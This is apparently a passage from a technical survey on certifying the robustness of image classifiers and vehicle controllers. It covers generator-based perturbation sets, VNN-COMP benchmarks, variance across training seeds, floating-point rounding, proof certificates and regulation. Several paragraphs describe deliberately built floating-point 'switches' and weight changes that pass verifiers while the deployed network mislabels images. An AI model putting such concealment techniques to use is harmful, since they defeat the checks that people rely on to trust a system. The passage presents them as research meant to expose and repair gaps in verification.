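Four evaluations prove robustness along the whole line, without relaxation. A line crosses the boundary of each first-layer neuron at most once, so 30 neurons divide it into at most 31 pieces, whereas branch and bound may have to check up to a billion cases. Later layers can divide the pieces further.

Brightness is unusually simple because the pixels change linearly with the brightness parameter b. When an image rotates, each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original, and the result is not a linear function of the angle. Fog and changes of facial expression have no obvious formula, so researchers produce them with an image generator by varying its input numbers, called latent variables.

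*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) describes two conditions that make such a generator useful for proofs. Moving in one direction should change only one feature, for instance the amount of rain but not the shape of the road. The feature should also change continuously, so that all milder versions of a change lie on the segment between the original and the strongest version. The verifier then has to check only this segment, which according to the paper reduces the computational complexity of a complete proof from exponential to polynomial.

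### When one input is still hard

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) shows that reducing the number of inputs does not always make a proof easy. The experiments used photographs of celebrities' faces, scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder turned a photograph and its mirror image into two lists of latent variables. A decoder could turn each point on the line between these lists into a picture, which ideally showed the same head at an intermediate angle. Another network detected 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young".

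The question had one input, the position along the line, but the decoder and detector together had almost 100,000 neurons. A fast zonotope method proved nothing, because a convex relaxation that contains two images must also contain their average, which here is a blend of a face turned left and a face turned right. A detector may give any answer on such a nonsensical picture. Following the line exactly avoids these pictures, but the decoder bends the line into so many segments that the exact method frequently ran out of memory.

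Mirman and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line piece by piece and replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. In tests on 100 pairs of photographs, it calculated the share of the line on which the attributes stayed the same. The results were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on average and took under 30 seconds. For one face, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. When the decoder added a moustache instead, 30 attributes provably stayed the same. "No beard" was not one of them, but it was still detected correctly on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

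### Camera movements and learned changes

In MetaRoom, a dataset of indoor scenes projected from measured points, the images change with the position of a virtual camera, but the VNN-COMP version does not give the verifier that position as a variable. Ladner and colleagues explain that its proposers projected the images in advance and gave the verifier a lower and an upper bound for each pixel over the whole camera movement. The networks have four or six layers and take images of 32 by 56 pixels, so the verifier has to handle 5,376 separate ranges instead of one camera variable.

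These ranges don't capture how the pixels change together, as in the brightness example. A proof still covers the camera movement, but it must also cover many images that no movement would produce. Verifiers nevertheless solved 99 of the 100 tasks in 2026. The movements are very small, with examples of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, so this result is little evidence of how verifiers would perform on larger ones.

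Another VNN-COMP benchmark, about shear, does use latent variables. Shear slants a digit, as italics slant a letter. Wu and colleagues describe this kind of problem in general. Their generator learns from pairs of unchanged and changed images, and the perturbation set for an image x is

{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

For each image, one network estimates the mean μ(x) of the latent variables that produce realistic changes, and another estimates their standard deviation σ(x). The set contains the changes whose latent variables are within δ standard deviations of the mean.

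Many generators end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Like the products in transformers, it does not become linear after a split. Wu and colleagues start with a loose enclosure of the sigmoid. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the real network does not produce, they tighten the enclosure around that point and try again. With ordinary pixel boxes, the same refinement raised the number of images proven robust from 57 to 96 on a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons.

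They then tested ordinarily trained classifiers on 100 correctly classified images per change, with a limit of 20 minutes each. The table shows how many images they could certify:

| Dataset | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
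| | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Changes of shape were much harder to certify than changes of brightness, even on digits. The CIFAR-10 results for fog are better than the MNIST results for shear, but this does not mean that photographs are easier to certify than digits, because the networks differ and a standard deviation of fog is not comparable with one of shear.

In VNN-COMP 2026, verifiers solved all 72 shear tasks. A task counts as solved if the verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so this result does not mean that all the images were robust, and it is consistent with the low figures in the table.

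Training on the relevant change considerably increases the share of images that can be certified. For sheared digits at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of 500 images on an ordinarily trained network and 86.6% on one whose training accounted for shear. A network trained against pixel attacks, without shear, reached 73.8%. Robustness to pixel changes thus seems to carry over partly, which gives some support for using pixel boxes to measure robustness.

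Testing on generated images would not have revealed all these differences. A network trained to rely on features that hold across different conditions classified 78.7% of images from the shear generator correctly, and the network trained against pixel attacks classified 79.5% correctly. But at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify only 37.0% of the images on the first network, half as many as on the second.

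### Controllers for aircraft and cars

The examples so far start from one image, but a proof can cover a range of situations if the generator's inputs include the state of a vehicle. LinearizeNN, also a VNN-COMP benchmark, concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the error in heading, and two latent variables for the surroundings. The verifier has to show that the controller's output stays within a set margin of a linear formula throughout a region of these inputs. An engineer can then use the formula and margin instead of the network to study the aircraft's motion.

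In the related cGAN benchmark, a generator produces an image from an input distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The property holds if the estimate stays close to the input distance. A proof therefore shows that the two networks are consistent, but it does not check either against a measured distance.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) apply the same idea to driving in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. They recorded images and steering commands in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reduced the images to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels. Their method, SEVIN, trains an encoder and decoder with eight latent variables. It groups the encoded images by steering command, such as left or right, and encloses each group in a convex region. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the controller gives the correct kind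 of command for every image the decoder can produce from each region.

The query has 8 inputs instead of 5,120, about 600 times fewer. These are the times for two safety properties, with brightness varying from 80% to 120%:

| Controller | Property | SEVIN (s) | Pixel-level (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet | steer left | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| | steer right | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| ResNet18 | steer left | 0.62 | 4.3 |
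| | steer right | 0.57 | 5.0 |

SEVIN was roughly 7 to 11 times faster, a much smaller gain than the reduction in inputs might suggest. Its network is deeper because the verifier has to compute bounds through the decoder as well as the controller. The two queries also cover different sets of images, so their times are not strictly comparable.

Both controllers met all five properties that Parameshwaran and Wang tested on unaltered simulator images. When brightness varied from 60% to 140%, ResNet18 still met all five, but NvidiaNet failed a stricter property that required a command between 0.1 and 0.4. When brightness varied from 50% to 150%, ResNet18 also failed this property and one of the safety properties. ResNet18 passed every test with motion blur.

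### What the generator leaves out

A proof of this kind covers every image that the generator can produce from the chosen range of latent variables, but it covers a real photograph only if the photograph is one of those images. A generator trained on light fog may be unable to produce dense fog, and it will probably omit a reflection or a dirty lens that never appeared in its training data. A pixel box avoids this uncertainty because anyone can check whether an image lies inside it.

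Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that partly addresses this problem. If the generator's training loss is low enough, then with high probability each real changed image is within some distance β of an image that the generator produces from latent variables with norm at most some α. But a proof for all such latent variables covers only the generated images. To cover the real ones, the classifier must also be robust to any change of size up to β around each generated image, which is the pixel-level problem again. Decoded images are often blurred, and the generator's errors around a sharp edge may be far larger than 2/255. Wu and colleagues also warn that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

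SEVIN relies on a similar assumption, that encoding and decoding an image barely changes the controller's command. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%. Researchers could measure this difference on photographs of real roads, but SEVIN's images all come from the simulator, so its results do not show how well the assumption would hold for real photographs.

SEVIN's regions also leave out many of the simulator's own images. Each region is built from latent points within two standard deviations of the group's mean. If the points were normally distributed with the same spread in all eight directions, only about 14% of them would be that close. A region can also contain points with the wrong label, because a point between two left-turn images usually decodes to another left turn but isn't guaranteed to.

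When a proof fails, Wu and colleagues recommend that a person inspect the counterexample. If the generated image is realistic, the classifier needs improvement; otherwise, the generator does. A successful proof provides no counterexample to inspect, so gaps in what the generator can produce are easy to miss.

Even two collections of photographs can differ considerably. Ladner and colleagues report that a traffic-sign network trained on German signs was 96.45% accurate on German images, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones, counting only the classes that the collections share. These are ordinary accuracies, not proofs, but a generator trained only on the German images could miss the same differences.

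Simulated images differ from photographs, so researchers need to test directly whether properties proven on simulated images also hold for photographs. They could do this by verifying one network on rendered and photographed versions of the same scenes. Combining the two driving studies would not provide this test, because SEVIN uses only simulated images, the dashcam study uses only photographs, and their networks and properties differ.

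### Are the proven changes large enough?

MetaRoom's camera movements are too small to matter on their own. If the image spans 60 degrees, a turn of 0.00025 degrees moves it by about one four-thousandth of a pixel, and a robot's camera will usually shake more than that. Many small proofs can cover a larger movement if it has few dimensions. Covering one millimetre in either direction along a single axis takes 100 proofs that each cover 0.01 millimetres either way. But a camera can move along three axes and turn around each of them, and dividing each of these six ranges into 100 parts would require a trillion proofs.

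The learned changes are harder to judge because δ has no physical unit. At δ = 0.1, the perturbation set contains about 8% of the changes that are likely under the generator if there is one latent variable, and less than 1% if there are two independent ones. A useful guarantee would have to cover most of these changes, which requires a δ of about 2 even with one variable. At δ = 0.5, the share of certified images had already fallen to 11% for fog and zero for shear.

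The results for brightness are more promising. A range of 60% to 140% includes many everyday changes in lighting, and SEVIN proved its properties for ResNet18 over that range in under a second each. Turning a head is also a large, clearly visible change, although each proof covers only one path for one face. Both results depend on a decoder, so a car maker or camera maker would still need evidence that the decoder's images match what its own cameras record.

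## From proofs about test images to a claim about a deployed system

A car maker that knows a network's certified accuracy on test images still has to decide whether the network is safe to use in a car. That decision rests on several claims, and proofs of local robustness support only the first:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No change within ε alters the network's answer on these images | A proof from a sound verifier |
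| The program in the car gives the same answers as the network in the proof | Bounds on rounding errors, or identical arithmetic in both |
| The network is provably robust on a similar share of new images | A random sample of images from the place of use |
| A retrained network will do as well | Several training runs, or a new verification |
| The changes that occur in use lie within the perturbation set | Measurements of cameras and weather, or limits on what an attacker can do |
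| Wrong or uncertified answers do no serious harm | Standard accuracy, a fallback and an analysis of the whole system |

### From test images to new images

A deployed system will almost never receive an image that lies within ε of one in the test set, so the certified share is useful only as an estimate for new images. If the test images are a random sample of the images the system will receive, statistics gives the precision of this estimate. For n images with a certified share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side has a confidence level of about 95%. If a verifier certifies 800 of 1,000 images, the standard error is

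√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126,

and the interval is 80% ± 2.5 points. With 100 images it would be ± 7.8 points, and with 10,000 it would be ± 0.8.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, suggest Hoeffding's inequality for this step. It holds for every sample size without approximation, but gives a wider interval, ± 4.3 points for 1,000 images. They also prove that if the network is correct and certified on 77.5% of all images the system could receive, its accuracy is at least 77.5% under any attack that changes each image by up to ε, because no such attack can make the network mislabel those images. The theorem assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that a change of up to ε never alters the true label.

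Both calculations require independent random images, and frames from a video are not independent. If 1,000 frames come from 20 drives, and the frames from each drive are so alike that the verifier certifies all of them or none, the sample effectively contains 20 images and the interval is ±17.5 points.

The first images in a file may not be a random sample. De Palma's first 500 ImageNet64 images were much harder to certify than the full set, by a margin that a random sample of that size would almost never show. Filtering the images, as in the VNN-COMP tasks for CIFAR-100, also biases the share certified, and no sampling formula corrects for it.

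A larger sample does not help if the system later receives different kinds of images. Suppose 10% of its images come from conditions that the test set lacks, such as snow, and the network is robust on none of them. A certified share of 80% then falls to 72%. Likewise, the traffic-sign network trained on German signs has a standard accuracy of 81.50% on Chinese signs, so its certified accuracy on them cannot be higher than that, however high it is on German signs.

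### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the images, so training with a different seed produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% standard accuracy. They did the same with a NASA dataset for recognising frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, which they reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels, but stopped at 84%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove robustness for the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

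The table shows the certified share averaged over the ten networks, its standard deviation, and the correlation between the networks' results on the first 50 images and on the other 50. It leaves out three of the six radii for Mars Frost.

| Dataset | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
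| | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The standard accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the standard deviation of their certified share was about 500 times as large. Networks with nearly the same standard accuracy can therefore differ widely in how much a verifier can prove about them.

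The spread depends on the choice of ε. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points could therefore arise if the radii that the networks tolerate differ by roughly 0.001, or 14%. The results count only successful proofs, so some of the spread may come from timeouts rather than differences in robustness.

Le and Cao conclude from the low correlations on Mars Frost that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on another. But 50 images are too few to establish this. At ε = 0.0006, a share measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 points, more than the whole spread between the networks, so a low correlation would be likely even if some networks really were better. On MNIST, the spread is much larger than the sampling error, and the good seeds did well on both halves.

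Le and Cao also compare the spread with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2 to almost 10 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and the comparison leads Le and Cao to consider the improvements unconvincing. The comparison is weak because their ten networks had ordinary training, while many of the 11 papers concern networks trained to be certifiable. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated certified training with three seeds for each of their selected configurations, the largest standard deviation was 0.5 points. If that is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so luck could easily explain an improvement of half a point but not one of 5 points.

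A proof about one network remains valid regardless of what other seeds would have produced. The spread between seeds matters when a manufacturer retrains the network, because the old certified accuracy is weak evidence about the new version. It also matters when developers train ten networks and keep the best. If all ten have a true certified share of 80% and their results on 1,000 images vary independently, the best will score about 82% on average. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting its results on another.

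### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a computer adds numbers depends on the processor, the software and how many images it processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs.

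In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that disproved the claims of two verifiers because of floating-point errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the network's real-number output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed program can produce. It proves that the usual bounding methods, even with careful rounding, can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

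Szász and colleagues added hidden switches to an MNIST network. One switch is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, in 64-bit arithmetic. In this order the result is 512, which is exact. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding discards each added 1 and the result is 0. They connected the neuron to the rest of the network so that a result of 0 changes the predicted class. The real-number network behaves normally, so a proof about it can be correct even though the deployed program mislabels almost every image.

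Of the five networks built this way, two react to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of additions. When a switch was triggered, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. One network had an accuracy of 0.11% when the PyTorch library ran it on a GPU one image at a time, and 98.11% when the same GPU processed ten images at once.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of them. All ten set-ups missed the precision switch and the switch with 512 ones. Six also missed an easier order switch, and all ten detected the easiest one. However, none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered the switch with 512 ones. They still count missing it as a failure, since a guarantee for every order should include this one.

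An attacker has to build such a switch deliberately. Using a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, Murray found that rounding also invalidates some certificates for naturally trained networks, but in 32-bit arithmetic these false certificates had Euclidean radii between only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, an attack on the certified test images produced no ordinary image file that contradicted a certificate. With 16-bit numbers, which some systems use to save time and memory, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

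Murray then deliberately changed the weights, adding a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes practically cancel in real arithmetic, so the certifier's results stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding the constant causes rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network's standard accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. With similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network, he disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

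His remedy adds the rounding error to the Lipschitz check. Suppose the computed margin is always within δ of the real margin, for the image and for everything in its perturbation set, and the real margin can fall by at most Kε. The certificate is then valid for the floating-point network if

computed margin > Kε + 2δ.

One δ covers the error at the original image and the other the error at the changed image. With a margin of 0.7 and Kε = 0.6, the check succeeds for δ = 0.01 and fails for δ = 0.1. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate he had disproved. It certified almost as many images as the real-number check on every network except the one for CIFAR-10, where additional measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. The method covers networks of fully connected layers and assumes the computer rounds every operation to the nearest number.

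Szász and colleagues do not propose a practically sound verifier, and they suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. But a verifier can bound the result without finding these extremes. With rounding to the nearest number, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, in any order, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. For the switch with 512 ones, the computed sum could therefore differ from the true value of 512 by up to about 1,026. This range includes 0, so a verifier that used this bound would detect the switch.

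Such bounds are safe but can be very wide in large networks. GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of Murray's five image networks. A manufacturer can avoid much of this loss by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed program. Fixed-point arithmetic, which works with scaled integers, can also help, because integers give the same sum in any order as long as the result fits in the available bits.

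### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also give a wrong result because of a programming error or rounding in its calculations. Instead of trusting it, a user can ask for a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, the record lists the final cases and the multipliers that the verifier used to bound each one.

The small network from the explanation of bounding methods has the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]². Its proof had three final cases:

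| Case | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| z₁ < 0 | 0.5 + ½(1 − x₁) + ½(1 + x₂) |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 + 2(1 − x₁) |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | 0.5 + (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) |

The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that each expression follows from the network's weights and the ReLU relaxation, and that no bracketed term is negative on the square. If all three hold, the margin is at least 0.5. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers ½, 1 and 2.

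Rounding by the verifier does little harm here, because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound and slightly inaccurate ones only make it a little lower. The checker can recompute the bound with exact fractions, and the proof is valid if the result is still positive. Such records would also let the organisers of VNN-COMP check claimed proofs.

Proof certificates can catch numerical errors in the verifier, but they don't by themselves cover rounding errors in the deployed program. An earlier attack, which Szász and colleagues include for comparison, exploits the verifier's errors. It fooled three of the eight set-ups for which they have a result, and all three used an optimisation solver. A checker with exact arithmetic would reject those proofs, but it would accept a correct proof about the network with 512 ones, because that proof is true of the real-number network. A proof covers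 the deployed program only if the property being proved includes the program's rounding errors.

Certificates for image networks can also become large. The average of 53,481 branches on Xu and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network means about 27,000 final cases per property. If each case required 5,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the certificate for one property would be about a gigabyte.

An alternative is to verify the certifier itself once, so that its individual results need no separate check. Lipschitz certifiers are small enough for this. The one Murray tested has a formal proof of correctness for real arithmetic, but it computes with exact fractions, which makes it very slow for large networks. Murray checked the theory behind his faster version with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without such a proof.

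### What a certificate adds to security

*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure and may amount to "security theater". Its central objection is that a certificate does not show that the label is correct, so an image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Researchers can exclude misclassified test images from certified accuracy, but a deployed system has no correct label to check against. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is provably robust on all of them, whether or not they show a cat.

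We therefore have to measure how well certification predicts correctness. Suppose a network labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and 660 of these correct answers and 30 of the 150 errors are certified. Then 660 of the 690 certified answers, or 96%, are correct, compared with 85% of all answers. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate where they are robust. Certified accuracy alone does not show whether a network has this pattern, because it leaves out the certified errors.

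Mangal and colleagues made the case for certification two years before *Position* appeared. One of their proposals is to run the certifier on every image the system receives and to reject uncertified images or pass them to a person. If an attacker has changed an image by at most ε, and the altered image is certified for ε, then the original lies within the certified region and gets the same label. The attacker therefore cannot have introduced an error. *Position* accepts this reasoning for attackers known to stay within ε, so the two papers disagree mainly about how often anyone can know that. Mangal and colleagues themselves list attacks with printed eyeglasses, T-shirts and patches on stop signs, which change a few pixels by far more than any usual ε.

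Checking every image also avoids the sampling problem, because each accepted answer has its own proof. However, an attacker may be able to force rejections. For every altered version of an image to be accepted, the network must be robust within 2ε of the original, because an altered version may lie ε away and the network must also be robust within ε of that version. The certifier also has to be fast. Lipschitz certificates are fast enough, but Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that took up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of the cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

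*Position* raises two further risks. Attackers can use certificates to rule out changes that cannot succeed, which narrows their search for one that can, so *Position* recommends restricting access to certificates. A guarantee may also make a company complacent about other defences. *Position* accepts the counterargument that any improvement in robustness is still an improvement, but predicts that users will overestimate its size. It calls for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

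Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to small pixel changes as necessary for critical systems, but not sufficient to protect them. This is easier to defend than a general claim of security, because a network that changes its answer after an invisible change to the image has a fault, whether or not an attacker would use such changes.

### What regulators ask for

*Position* says that ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both require organisations to monitor and assess many kinds of risk continuously. Certified accuracy could be one input to that process. *Position* suggests that recording certificates may be enough to satisfy the auditors of smaller organisations, while larger organisations will need to decide what staff and other software should do with the certificates.

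The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attacks, including adversarial examples where appropriate, but it does not prescribe formal proofs. Aviation has more specific rules. DO-333, a supplement to the DO-178C standard for aircraft software, allows formal proofs to replace some tests if the applicant justifies that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. An applicant who proves a property of the source code and wants to omit tests of the finished program must also show that the property still holds after compilation. Similarly, an applicant who proves a property of a network in real-number arithmetic would need to show that it also holds for the floating-point program on board.

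### A reporting standard

Readers could judge a result on real images much more easily if it came with the following information:

1. **Unfiltered test images.** Use the full test set or a random sample, state its size, and keep it separate from the images used to choose settings.
2. **Standard and certified accuracy together.** Report both for the same network and images, along with the share of certified errors.
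3. **Timeouts.** Give their number separately from counterexamples, so that readers can calculate the range for robust accuracy.
4. **A justified perturbation set.** Explain which attacker or natural change the set represents and why ε is large enough.
5. **Several seeds.** Report the mean and spread over repeated training runs, including the weaker ones.
6. **Verification time.** State the limit per image, the total time and the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues also recommend short limits.
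7. **An attack baseline.** Report accuracy under a strong attack on the same images.
8. **The arithmetic covered.** State whether the guarantee applies to real numbers or to the deployed program, and on which hardware and software.

None of the results on photographs described so far satisfies all eight points. De Palma's CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results come close. They cover the full test sets, average over six training runs, and include standard accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy. But they use conventional values of ε, and the proofs do not cover rounding in a deployed program.

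Ladner and colleagues report timeouts most clearly, for 10,000 images per network, but they cover only one network of each design and radius. Kaulen and colleagues report verification times and the spread across seeds, though they used the test set to choose the settings for their main results. The ImageNet results for randomized smoothing come from 100 images, and the guarantee is probabilistic.

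Murray's certifier gives a guarantee that covers floating-point arithmetic, which nearly all other results leave out, and he ran it on entire test sets. But the networks are small, and the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141 covers a change of only about two thirds of a brightness step in every pixel value.
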